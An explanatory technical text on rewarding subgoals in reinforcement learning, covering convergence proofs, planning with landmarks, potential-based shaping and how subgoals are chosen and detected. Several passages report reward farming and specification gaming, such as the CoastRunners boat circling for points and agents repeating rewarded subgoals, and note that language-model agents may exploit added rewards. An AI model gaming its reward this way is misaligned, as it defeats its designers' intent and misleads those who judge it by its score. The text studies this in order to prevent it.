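Even an agent that never has to stumble on the goal can benefit from subgoal rewards. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, prove this for synchronous value iteration, a method that works out a policy from a complete description of the task. It keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the discounted reward obtainable from each state, starts all the estimates at zero, and repeatedly recalculates all of them at once from the previous ones:

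$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma V_k(s') \,\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. Zhai and colleagues assume each action has only one possible result. After some number of updates, the agent follows the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest value in the brackets. Zhai and colleagues ask how many updates are needed before this policy leads from the start to the goal.

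Suppose first that only the goal pays, with a reward of $B$. The first update gives the value $B$ to every state one step from the goal, and the second gives $\gamma B$ to every state two steps away. After $k$ updates, a state at distance $d$ from the goal has the value

$$V_k(s) = \begin{cases} \gamma^{d-1} B & \text{if } d \le k \\ 0 & \text{if } d > k \end{cases}$$

Far from the goal, all the values are still zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. The value of the starting state becomes positive after $D$ updates, where $D$ is its distance from the goal. From then on, each greedy action takes the agent one step closer to the goal.

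Now add a reward $B_I$ for each of $N$ subgoals. Zhai and colleagues require the subgoals to be one-way, which means that the agent can reach each of them at most once in an episode. In what they call the single-path setting, every route to the goal also passes through all the subgoals in the same order. The value of a state is then a sum over the subgoals still ahead and the goal itself:

$$V_k(s) = \sum_{l \,:\, d_l \le k} \gamma^{d_l - 1} B_l$$

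where $d_l$ is the distance to item $l$ and $B_l$ is its reward. Every route to the later items runs through the next subgoal, so a step toward that subgoal is also a step toward all the others. A wrong step shortens none of these distances, so its value is at most $\gamma$ times that of the right step. As soon as $k$ is at least the distance to the next subgoal, the sum is positive and the greedy policy heads there. On arrival, the agent can't collect the same reward again, and the argument repeats for the following subgoal. The number of updates needed is therefore the longest gap:

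$$\max\{\, D(s_0, s_1),\; D(s_1, s_2),\; \ldots,\; D(s_N, \text{goal}) \,\}$$

where $s_0$ is the start, $s_1$ to $s_N$ are the subgoals and $D(s, s')$ is the distance from one state to another. The greedy policy still takes a shortest path.

In Zhai and colleagues' example of a four-by-four grid with walls, the start is 8 steps from the goal. Two one-way subgoals divide the route into gaps of at most 3 steps, so the number of updates falls from 8 to 3. In the task with the key and the box, attempt C took 12, 8, 11 and 9 steps to achieve its four subgoals. If these are the shortest distances, the number of updates falls from 40 to 12. If the mark were 60 steps from the box instead of 9, the number would fall only from 91 to 60.

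The proof treats each subgoal as a single state, but "has picked up the key" can become true in several states, for example with the agent on either side of the key. The quickest way to the key may then leave the agent farther from the door, so the proof no longer guarantees a shortest path.

These savings are much smaller than the fall from 10,000 attempts to 40. The whole route can't be longer than the number of gaps times the longest gap, so $N$ subgoals before the goal can reduce the number of updates by a factor of $N+1$ at most. Value iteration starts with a model of the environment, so subgoal rewards only shorten the distance over which information about a reward has to spread. An agent learning by trial and error also has to find the reward.

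### When there are several routes

Most games don't force the player along a single path. In the multi-path setting, the agent can choose between routes, each of which passes through at least some minimum number of subgoals in order. Zhai and colleagues put Pacman, Dota 2 and StarCraft II in this class.

If the goal's reward is not much larger than a subgoal's, an agent following the greedy policy goes to the nearest subgoal it can reach directly, then to the nearest one from there. It can't return to any subgoal and there are finitely many, so it eventually reaches a state from which it can get to the goal without passing through another subgoal. The number of updates needed to learn this policy depends on the distance from each state to its nearest subgoal, not on the distance to the goal. Zhai and colleagues prove this only for certain combinations of discount factor, spacing and reward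 size, but they also observed success outside those conditions.

However, the agent may take a long route to the goal, because the nearest subgoal can lie in the wrong direction. Zhai and colleagues tested this in a nine-by-nine grid with three routes to the goal, each blocked by locked doors. The shortest takes 12 steps. The agent earned 2 points for each key it picked up and each door it opened, and either 10 or 1,000 points for reaching the goal. It learned by Q-learning, which is related to value iteration but updates its estimates from the agent's own experience. The table gives the number of successes among 100 separately trained agents and the average number of steps they took.

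| Training episodes | Successes, goal worth 10 | Steps, goal worth 10 | Successes, goal worth 1,000 | Steps, goal worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64 | 95.5 | 71 | 84.4 |
| 150 | 99 | 24.7 | 100 | 22.5 |
| 350 | 100 | 22.7 | 100 | 20.9 |
| 1,550 | 100 | 23.4 | 100 | 13.0 |
| 3,150 | 100 | 24.0 | 100 | 12.2 |

When reaching the goal earned 1,000 points, the agents found a long route early and took more than 1,000 further episodes to switch to the short one. When it earned 10 points, they never switched, and their average route grew slightly longer between episodes 350 and 3,150.

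The discount factor of 0.9 explains why. A goal worth 10 points adds 3.1 to the return if the agent reaches it in 12 steps and 0.9 if it takes 24. The short route gains only 2.2 points, while the long route has four more keys and doors, worth 8 points before discounting, so the agents that settled on 24 steps had learned correctly from the rewards they were given. With a goal worth 1,000 points, the short route gains 225, and no number of keys in this grid could make up for that.

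### Speedups in experiments

Zhai and colleagues also trained a Pacman agent by Q-learning. Pacman wins by eating all the food pellets before a ghost catches it. The agent received 10 points for a win and -10 for a loss. The researchers compared four reward schemes by the trained agent's win rate, measuring each rate over 1,000 test games.

| Extra rewards | 500 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 2,000 episodes | 2,500 episodes |
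|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.6% | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| 1 per pellet | 33.0% | 78.0% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| 10 per pellet | 57.8% | 93.6% | 97.0% | 97.9% |
| 1 per pellet and 1 per move survived | 1.9% | 2.5% | 7.7% | 12.9% |

After 500 episodes, the agent without food rewards had learned almost nothing, while the one given 10 points per pellet won more than half its games. By 2,500 episodes, the first three schemes were within 2.4 percentage points of one another. The food rewards mainly sped up learning. With 10 points per pellet, the agent reached a win rate of about 94% in half as many episodes as it did without them.

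The survival reward did far more harm than the food rewards did good. Pacman can eat each pellet only once, but it can survive another move again and again. Zhai and colleagues report that the agent concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and that the ghost eventually caught it. (They also construct a small grid in which the agent stays forever at a subgoal that pays on every visit.)

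Their other two tests used MiniGrid, the collection that includes DoorKey. One was a seven-by-seven maze with a single path, where the goal was worth 10 points and marked squares along the way were worth 1 each. After 36 training episodes, all 100 agents with subgoal rewards could reach the goal, compared with 10 of the 100 without them. The other was a grid with three routes behind locked doors, where keys and doors were worth 2 points each. After 40 episodes, 90 agents with subgoal rewards succeeded, compared with 3 without them. Only 74 agents without subgoal rewards succeeded even after 160 episodes, so they needed more than four times as long to reach 90.

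DQN, A2C and PPO, three widely used algorithms that train neural networks, also learned faster with the extra rewards, which the theorems don't establish because they cover only value iteration. But all these tasks are small, and random actions find the goal often enough that learning can start without the extra rewards. Judging from the results, learning was two to four times faster or more, a much smaller gain than the exponential savings in the idealised arithmetic.

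*Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) finds a similar dependence on sparsity for curricula, which train an agent on easier versions of a task first. The paper analyses a simple target-interception task in which the experimenter can set how close the agent must come to the target before it gets an informative reward. A curriculum helps only slightly when informative rewards are frequent, but when they are rare, the agent may not learn at all without one. A curriculum changes the task instead of adding rewards for subgoals, but both methods give the agent something to learn from before it can complete the full task.

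### The same saving in planning

A planner faces a similar problem when it searches for a sequence of actions. Suppose it can try $b$ actions in every state, and the shortest solution takes $d$ actions. A breadth-first search, which tries all the sequences of one action, then all those of two, and so on, examines on the order of $b^d$ sequences. Now suppose that $k$ subgoals, the last of which is the goal, divide the solution into equal parts of $d/k$ actions. The planner can search for each subgoal from the one before. Chan, Roberts and Nau (2025), in *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning*, give the cost in this ideal case as

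$$k \cdot b^{d/k}$$

With four actions and a solution of 12 steps, $b^d$ is about 16.8 million. Four evenly spaced subgoals reduce it to $4 \times 4^3 = 256$. If the four gaps are 9, 1, 1 and 1 steps long, the total is $4^9 + 4 + 4 + 4$, or about 262,000. As with value iteration, the longest gap largely determines the amount of search, but here that amount grows exponentially with the gap's length.

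If longer tasks have proportionally more subgoals, so that the gap $g = d/k$ stays fixed, the amount of search is $(d/g) \cdot b^g$, which grows linearly with $d$. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* gives assumptions under which hierarchical problem solving, which works out a coarse solution before the details, reduces the search from exponential to linear in the solution length.

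The formula overstates the saving in small worlds, because a search that remembers visited states never has to examine more states than exist, and a grid of 16 cells has far fewer states than $4^{12}$. The formula also assumes that the next subgoal is equally far away however the agent reached the previous one. Chan and colleagues point out that a planner may reach a landmark in a way that makes a later landmark, or even the goal, unreachable.

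Their planner, LAMP, therefore considers both the next landmark and the final goal. It is designed for tasks in which actions have uncertain results. It uses simulated attempts to estimate how good each action is for reaching the landmark and for reaching the goal, then chooses an action by a weighted average of the two estimates. LAMP did significantly better than the same method without landmarks in five of six kinds of task. The best weight differed from task to task, and landmarks tended to help most when the planner could run only a few simulations.

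### Learning without subgoal rewards

With a sparse reward, an agent takes exponentially long to learn partly because it explores at random. On the cliff, an agent that remembered which actions had made it fall would fall at most once in each state. It would reach the end within about $N^2$ steps without any reward on the way.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study how far this holds in general. They compare an agent that sees the reward for every step with one that sees only the total at the end, which is like telling an agent afterwards that it achieved three subgoals instead of telling it each time. Their algorithm needs only the totals. It favours policies that could still turn out to be good given everything observed so far. For a given set of candidate value and reward functions, the number of attempts it needs grows roughly as

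$$\frac{C \cdot H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an attempt and $\varepsilon$ is how far the learned policy may fall short of the best. $C$, the coverability, measures how widely the states and actions visited by different policies are spread. It is never larger than the number of state–action pairs, so it is small on the cliff. It can be enormous when each sequence of choices leads somewhere new.

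The bound doesn't grow exponentially with $H$, so a long task with only a final reward may still be learnable. But the algorithm has to solve a difficult optimization problem at every round, and it needs a set of candidate functions that contains a good approximation to the truth. Rewards along the way can also be essential even in a very short task. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step task in which an agent that sees only the total reward needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With a reward after each step, known algorithms need a number of attempts that grows only with the square of the number of features.

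An agent can also explore by setting its own intermediate goals. In *DISCOVER* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025), the agent chooses each goal from the states it has already reached. It prefers goals that it can probably reach again, that it can't yet reach reliably, and that seem to lie in the direction of the final target. It estimates all of this from its own experience and isn't given any subgoals. Under simplifying assumptions, Diaz-Bone and colleagues prove a bound on the number of episodes before the target comes within reach. The bound grows linearly with the distance to the target and doesn't depend on how many other goals the agent could have pursued.

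The assumptions are strong, because the agent must also learn from practising one goal how far that goal is from the target. Diaz-Bone and colleagues acknowledge that value estimates learned by neural networks don't usually meet the proof's requirements. But in their experiments on simulated movement and manipulation, the method solved tasks that earlier exploration methods could not.

### Bottlenecks that earn nothing

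Molinghen and Lenaerts showed with a small grid that rewarding a higher share of transitions doesn't in itself make a task easier. They think it matters more whether the bottlenecks, which every solution must pass through, are rewarded.

They tested the effects of unrewarded bottlenecks, or zero-incentive dynamics, in a separate task called the Laser Learning Environment. In this grid world, several agents have to cooperate. An agent can block a laser of its own colour so that the others can pass, but it dies if it walks into a beam of another colour. The agents get 1 point for collecting a gem or reaching an exit and lose 1 for dying. They get nothing for crossing a laser, although they can't finish without doing so.

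Molinghen and Lenaerts trained five algorithms for 4 million steps on a map with four agents and three lasers. Two of the algorithms, MASER and HAVEN, are designed to find and use subgoals for themselves, and had beaten more general algorithms on a benchmark based on StarCraft. On this map, neither did better than VDN, a simpler algorithm that doesn't look for subgoals. When the researchers added a reward for crossing each laser, all five algorithms learned to complete the task.

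Their explanation is that both methods implicitly need the subgoals to earn rewards already. MASER, for example, picks subgoals partly by the return it expects from them, so it is unlikely to pick a laser crossing that has never led to a reward. Methods that identify what successful attempts have in common have a related problem, because they can't start until some attempts have succeeded. The experiment covers only two subgoal methods on one map, so other methods might still find the crossings.

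In a second experiment, Molinghen and Lenaerts varied the timing of the reward. On a smaller map with two lasers, the team received a reward the first time each agent crossed each laser, either immediately or one to four steps later. They added these rewards in a way that leaves the best policy unchanged. They also gave the team any pending rewards when an episode ran out of time, so that a longer delay wouldn't mean fewer rewards.

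The agents learned good policies significantly faster with immediate rewards than with none. The longer the delay, the worse the policies they learned, even though each agent's input included the number of steps since it had crossed each laser. By Zhai and colleagues' analysis, a delay of four steps should matter little, since it moves the reward only four steps further from the start. But an agent that learns by trial and error takes other actions during those four steps, and has to find out that the earlier crossing earned the reward.

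## Can subgoals be rewarded without changing what the agent should do?

In the laser experiment with delayed rewards, Molinghen and Lenaerts gave their subgoal rewards a special form that leaves the best policy unchanged. Most subgoal rewards don't have this form, so an agent may earn more by repeating a subgoal forever, or by achieving many subgoals but rarely completing the task.

### Rewards that the agent can collect again

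Zhai and colleagues give a small example in which the goal is worth 10 points, a subgoal is worth 100 and the discount factor is 0.9. Once at the subgoal, the agent can stay there by walking into a wall, and it gets another 100 points each time. Staying forever is worth

$$100 + 0.9 \times 100 + 0.9^2 \times 100 + \cdots = \frac{100}{1 - 0.9} = 1{,}000 .$$

Leaving for the goal earns at most 10. The greedy policy never goes to the goal, however long value iteration runs, and this is optimal under these rewards. A common name for this behaviour is reward farming.

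A smaller subgoal reward prevents farming only if it is very small. Suppose the agent is at the subgoal, $d$ steps from a goal worth $B$. Staying one more step earns the subgoal reward again but delays the goal, so leaving is better only if the subgoal reward is below $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{d-1}B$. In this example, the limit is 1 point if the goal is one step away and about 0.14 points if it is 20 steps away.

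Zhai and colleagues recommend small rewards for anything the agent can repeat, and point out that the rewards OpenAI used to train its agent for the video game Dota 2 fit this advice. Winning earned 5 points. Gaining experience earned 0.002 and gaining gold earned 0.006, and a player does both throughout the game. Destroying a tower, which can be done only once for each tower, earned between 2.25 and 4.5.

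Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) reported an early case of reward farming in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding toward the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a few states in a row. Each move loses 1 point, and each move toward the goal earns a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point each time it repeats the pair, and it can do so forever.

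The best-known case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but doesn't directly reward finishing it. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a finished race, but their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

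Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use the boat to illustrate how rewards along the way can change the best policy. The example differs slightly from subgoal rewards, because the points for targets were the game's own score, which the researchers who trained the boat had taken as a measure of how well it raced.

### Paying for each subgoal only once

If the agent can collect each subgoal reward only once per attempt, it can't accumulate reward by repeating subgoals. But the rewards can still favour the wrong policy.

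Suppose the grid world with the key and the box has two routes to the key. Policy A takes the safe but slow route. It always gets the key, opens the door and lifts the box, but it has time to put the box on the mark in only 10% of attempts. Policy B takes the quick route, which crosses a pit. In 40% of attempts, the agent falls in and achieves no subgoals. In the other 60%, it achieves the first three subgoals with time to spare, and 90% of the time it then puts the box on the mark, so it succeeds in 54% of all attempts.

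Let success earn 1 point and each of the first three subgoals earn a bonus $b$. Without discounting, the average returns are

$$\text{A: } 3b + 0.10 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.6 \times 3b + 0.54 = 1.8b + 0.54 .$$

A earns more than B when $1.2b$ exceeds 0.44, or when $b$ is above about 0.37. With a bonus of 1 per subgoal, A earns 3.10 and B earns 2.34, so a perfect learner would choose A, even though it fails nine times out of ten. If success counts as the fourth subgoal, these returns are also the policies' average subgoal counts, so comparing the policies by average count would favor A too.

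For any two policies, the critical bonus is the difference in success rate divided by the difference in the average number of rewarded subgoals. A designer rarely knows either difference before training, so it is hard to choose a bonus that is sure to be small enough.

One-time bonuses don't cause this problem when there is no discounting, some policy always succeeds, and every solution includes all the subgoals. That policy collects every bonus as well as the final reward, so no other policy can earn more. The conflict between A and B arises because neither can succeed every time. Alternative routes can cause a similar conflict, as in Zhai and colleagues' grid with locked doors, where agents kept to the longer route.

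### Rewarding changes in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a way to add rewards that avoids both problems. They give each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the usual reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) .$$

In potential-based shaping, the agent gains points when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses them when it moves back. Without discounting, the points from any path that ends where it began add up to zero.

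To see why this doesn't change the best policy, add up the extra rewards over an attempt of $T$ steps, discounting each as usual:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\bigr] + \bigl[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\bigr] + \cdots + \bigl[\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\bigr]$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) puts it, the new return $G'$ of a trajectory is

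$$G'(\tau) = G(\tau) + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) .$$

The agent's policy doesn't affect the starting state, so if the final potential is zero, shaping changes the average return of every policy by the same amount. The ranking of policies, including which one is best, therefore stays the same.

Now let the potential in the grid world be $b$ times the number of subgoals achieved, and zero once the attempt is over. Policy A gains $3b$ in every attempt and loses it at the end, so its average return is 0.10 for any $b$. Policy B gains and loses $3b$ in 60% of its attempts, and its average return is 0.54. The table shows the returns for $b = 1$.

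| Rewards | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Success, plus 1 for each subgoal | 3.10 | 2.34 |
| Success, plus shaping with a final potential of zero | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Success, plus shaping with the potential kept at the end | 3.10 | 2.34 |

Shaping also removes the incentive to stand at the wall in Zhai and colleagues' example. If the subgoal has a potential of 100 instead of a reward of 100, each step spent there earns $0.9 \times 100 - 100 = -10$. Staying forever earns a discounted total of −100, while stepping to a goal one step away earns $10 - 100 = -90$. Leaving is therefore better by 10, which is the reward for reaching the goal.

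Ng, Harada and Russell's own proof, as Klassen presents it, looks at one action at a time. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest average return available to an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$. It equals the reward for that action plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\bigr]$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right:

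$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\, r + \underbrace{\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)}_{F(s,s')} + \gamma \max_{a'} \bigl( Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s') \bigr) \bigr]$$

This is the same equation for the task with shaped rewards, where $Q^* - \Phi$ replaces $Q^*$. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action doesn't change. The proof doesn't depend on what $\Phi$ measures or how the environment works, so even a badly chosen potential leaves the best policy unchanged.

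Ng, Harada and Russell also prove a kind of converse. Without further assumptions about the task, any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them by a positive number, can make a worse policy optimal. A one-time bonus can still be harmless in a particular task, such as a maze with a single path.

### Why the potential must be zero at the end

As the last row of the table shows, if the agent keeps its potential when the attempt ends, the returns are the same as with one-time bonuses. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. No step follows the final one to subtract its potential, so the final potential must be zero. If an attempt can go on forever, this condition isn't needed, because discounting shrinks the last term to zero.

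The next table shows the shaping rewards for the earlier near miss, in which the agent lifts the box but never puts it on the mark. The potential is the subgoal count, and $\gamma$ is 0.99.

| Step | What happens | Shaping reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | The agent walks to the key | 0 |
| 12 | It takes the key | 0.99 |
| 13–19 | It walks to the door | −0.01 |
| 20 | It opens the door | 0.98 |
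| 21–30 | It walks to the box | −0.02 |
| 31 | It lifts the box | 0.97 |
| 32–99 | It carries the box about | −0.03 |
| 100 | The attempt ends | −3 |

After discounting, these rewards add up to zero. Discounting causes the small negative rewards. For example, an agent with a potential of 3 loses 0.03 for each step it waits.

If the agent puts the box on the mark at step 40 instead, that step earns $1 - 3 = -2$. This is still 1 point better than continuing to walk, because the small losses and the final −3 that follow are together worth −3 at step 40.

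Environments often stop an attempt before it is finished, as the grid world does after 100 steps. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) handles this by setting the potential to zero at the last step, whatever state the agent is in, so the potential depends on time as well as state. An agent that can't tell how much time is left can't predict the resulting loss at step 100.

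Although the shaping rewards cancel over a whole attempt, they can still speed up learning because the gains come before the losses. Okudo and Yamada cite Eric Wiewiora's proof that a Q-learning agent with shaping makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping rewards but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to its value estimates for state $s$. With a subgoal potential, the agent in effect starts with higher value estimates for states with more subgoals achieved, and it corrects these estimates through experience.

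### Why the agent needs to know the count

Each state must have a single potential, but the subgoal count depends on what the agent has already done in the attempt. Picking up the key raises the potential only the first time, not when the agent puts it back and picks it up again. An agent that sees only the grid can't tell these two cases apart.

The potentials still cancel over the whole attempt, but methods such as Q-learning store one value for each state and update it using the value of the next state. If the agent can reach the same visible state with different counts, the potential it receives on arrival may differ from the average amount built into the stored value, in which case the two don't cancel. The usual remedy is to include the count in the state.

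Wang, Poloczek and Jiang (2019), in *Exploration via Cost-Aware Subgoal Design*, do this by replacing each state $s$ with a pair $(s, i)$, where $i$ is the number of subgoals reached so far. Each subgoal has its own potential, which is highest in the states that achieve it and can guide the agent towards them. When the agent reaches a subgoal, the method switches to the next potential, but the added reward doesn't include the difference between the two. The switch can therefore act as a one-time bonus, and the guarantee doesn't cover the whole attempt. The method limits this risk by choosing subgoals according to how well the trained agent does on the task's original reward.

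Okudo and Yamada instead let the potential depend on the history $h$ of states visited so far. The extra reward is $\gamma\Phi(h') - \Phi(h)$, where $h'$ is the history after the next step, and the potential terms cancel in the same way.

### The experiment with flags

Ng, Harada and Russell tested a subgoal potential in a grid world where the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal. The agent lost 1 point per step, and rewards were not discounted. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction. They enlarged the state to record the flags collected so far.

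Their first potential was an estimate of the cost still to come:

$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\; t$$

Here $n$ is the number of flags collected, and $t$ is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. The five stages are the four flags and the goal, and the 0.5 places the agent halfway through its current stage. If $t$ is 50, the potential starts at −45, rises by 10 with each flag to −5, and then rises by 5 to zero at the goal. Apart from that last rise, this is a reward of 10 points per flag, based on a count that treats all the stages as equally long.

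The agent receives the same 45 points from shaping on every attempt that reaches the goal, so it still does best by taking as few steps as possible. The researchers also tested a second, more finely tuned potential, and they report that potentials based on subgoals or distance can substantially reduce learning time.

### Subgoals chosen by people

Okudo and Yamada tested whether people without special training could supply the subgoals. Their potential function is the number of subgoals achieved times a constant, $\eta$. In their three tasks, an agent walks through four connected rooms to a goal, steers a ball around obstacles to a target, or uses a simulated robot arm to grasp an object and move it to a given place.

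For each of the first two tasks, ten people picked two subgoals on a map. For the robot, five people described in words how they would teach the task, and all gave the same subgoals: move to where the object can be grasped, then grasp it.

The researchers compared this method with three others. One used the same formula with randomly chosen subgoals, and another used no shaping. The third used a "naive" potential, which was $\eta$ while the agent was at a subgoal and zero otherwise. The table shows how much training each method needed to reach a given level of performance, measured in episodes for the first two tasks and in longer blocks called epochs for the robot.

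| Task and level | People's subgoals | Random subgoals | No shaping | Naive potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, 50 steps to the goal | 35.9 | 37.7 | 53.9 | 376 |
| Ball, 1,000 steps to the target | 63.7 | 72.4 | 101 | 92.0 |
| Robot arm, 60% success | 75.1 | 175 | 110 | 189 |

People's subgoals gave the fastest learning on average in all three rows, but some of the differences were not statistically significant. In the four rooms, the only significant difference was that the naive potential was slower than the other three methods. In the ball task, people's subgoals and random ones were both significantly faster than no shaping, but not significantly different from each other. With the robot, people's subgoals were significantly faster than random ones and the naive potential, but not significantly faster than no shaping.

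The random subgoals may have done well in the first two tasks because many of them lay on a best route. Okudo and Yamada estimate that about 65% did in the four rooms and about 20% in the ball task, while none did in the robot task.

The naive potential and the count both satisfy Ng, Harada and Russell's formula. But in the four rooms, agents trained with the naive potential took 552 steps on average at the end of training, compared with 19 for agents trained with the count. This is probably because an agent with the naive potential loses $\eta$ as soon as it leaves a subgoal, even if it leaves in the right direction, while an agent with the count keeps the gain as it moves on. The theorem is about which policy is best, and an agent may take a very long time to learn that policy.

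Learning speed was also very sensitive to $\eta$, although in theory every value leaves the best policy the same. In the four rooms, a value of 1 could make learning worse. The best values in the first two tasks were one-hundredth of the goal's reward. Okudo and Yamada found them by trying several values, which takes training time.

### Does shaping need a good potential?

Even a wrong potential leaves the best policy unchanged, provided it is zero at the end of the episode, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. That paper uses a model that processes images and text to help supply the potential. To speed up learning, though, the potential has to be reasonably good. Zhai and colleagues conflate these two requirements when they object that the conditions on the potential are generally hard to satisfy. They write that in practice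 the potential is usually a neural network, which takes extra engineering, while a one-time bonus is easy to add.

The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. Klassen notes that the best achievable shaped return is then zero from every state, which makes learning easy because any mistake immediately gives a negative average reward. But knowing all those values would mean having already solved the task. The subgoal count is an easier-to-compute substitute, though a poor one if the gaps between subgoals are very uneven.

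The agent can also learn the potential during training. In *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* (2021), Okudo and Yamada group the states of an attempt by the number of subgoals achieved. A person still lists the subgoals, but the agent learns a value for each group. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential can change over time without affecting the best policy. For the sum to cancel, each step has to subtract the amount that the previous step added, even if the estimate has changed since. Some trainers of language-model agents also use learned potentials, while others reward subgoals only in attempts that succeed.

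Not every reward can be turned into a safe one, though. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method in 2015 for converting any added reward into a potential-based one, but Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion can change the best policy. In the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bahrpeyma also treats it as an open practical question when the guarantees hold under common modern training techniques, such as reusing stored experience and rescaling rewards.

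### The case for approximate shaping

A more serious objection is that subgoal rewards can fail to distinguish near misses from other failures, which they were supposed to do. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if only the goal earns a reward and the final potential is always zero, every attempt that misses the goal has the same return, whether the agent achieved three subgoals or none.

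How much this matters depends on the training algorithm. Q-learning updates its estimates after each step, so it can benefit from the early gains. But exact shaping doesn't help an algorithm that learns only from each attempt's total return, without discounting, when all attempts begin in the same state. Shaping then adds the same constant to every total, so the differences between attempts don't change. Nearly all reinforcement learning for language models uses no discounting and learns from complete returns, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

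*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* therefore leaves the final potential as it is, giving up the guarantee in order to speed up learning more. Near misses then earn more than complete failures, but policy A also earns more than policy B if the potential per subgoal is above 0.37.

The formula for the shaped return implies that, if the final potential always lies between 0 and $M$, keeping it can change the difference between two policies' average returns by at most $M$. The best policy under the shaped rewards is therefore at most $M$ worse than the best policy under the original rewards. With three subgoals worth 0.01 each and a goal worth 1, the loss is at most 0.03, or, without discounting, three percentage points of success. The same limit applies to Okudo and Yamada's method, because their algorithm as printed doesn't set the potential to zero at the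 end. In the four rooms, with two subgoals each worth one-hundredth of the goal's reward, the loss is at most 2% of that reward.

Another compromise is to fade out the extra rewards. Behboudian and colleagues reduce them to zero by the end of training, so that only the original reward remains. In the example, B becomes the better policy once the bonus falls below 0.37. But the agent still has to discover this, and if it has already settled on the safe route, it may rarely try the quick one.

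Yang and colleagues describe shaping for language models as guiding behaviour without substantially changing the best policy, a looser standard than Ng, Harada and Russell's. They also warn that every added reward gives the model something new to exploit, and recommend developing shaping and protection against exploitation together.

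## Where do the subgoals come from, and who decides that one has been achieved?

In the grid world, the layout of the rooms determines the subgoals, and a few lines of code can check whether each one has been achieved. Most tasks have neither obvious subgoals nor a simple way to check them. When a robot folds a T-shirt, for example, no variable in its software records whether the shirt is flat. A person or a program has to choose the subgoals, and a subgoal detector has to recognise when each one has been achieved.

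### Lists written by people

The simplest source of subgoals is a person who knows the task. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) wrote two lists of stages for a two-armed robot that folds T-shirts. The coarse list has five stages: grab the shirt from a pile, move it to the centre of the table, flatten it, fold it, and put it in the corner. The fine list has eight, because it merges the first two stages and splits the folding into five motions, such as folding in the near side or turning the shirt by 90 degrees.

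Annotators then watched videos of people operating the robot and marked where each stage began and ended. The researchers discarded every demonstration that didn't contain the complete sequence, and didn't train on those with serious mistakes. The remaining demonstrations all follow the list, so they can't show whether a shirt could also be folded another way.

### Finding subgoals in recorded attempts

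Paul and colleagues let an algorithm divide up expert demonstrations. The user chooses only the number of subgoals, and the algorithm works as follows:

1. Cut each demonstration into that many equal parts, and label every state with the number of its part.
2. Train a neural network to predict the label from the state.
3. Relabel each demonstration using the network's predictions. A method called dynamic time warping finds the labels that fit the predictions best while keeping the parts in order.
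4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until few labels change.

Suppose one demonstration of the grid world takes 40 steps and reaches the key at step 12, while a slower one takes 60 and reaches it at step 30. If each is divided into four equal parts, the first part ends at step 10 in the first demonstration and step 15 in the second, so some states on the way to the key have label 1 in the first and label 2 in the second. The network has to give similar states similar labels, so the relabelling moves the boundaries to similar places in both demonstrations. But the procedure doesn't ensure that those places are important, like the door.

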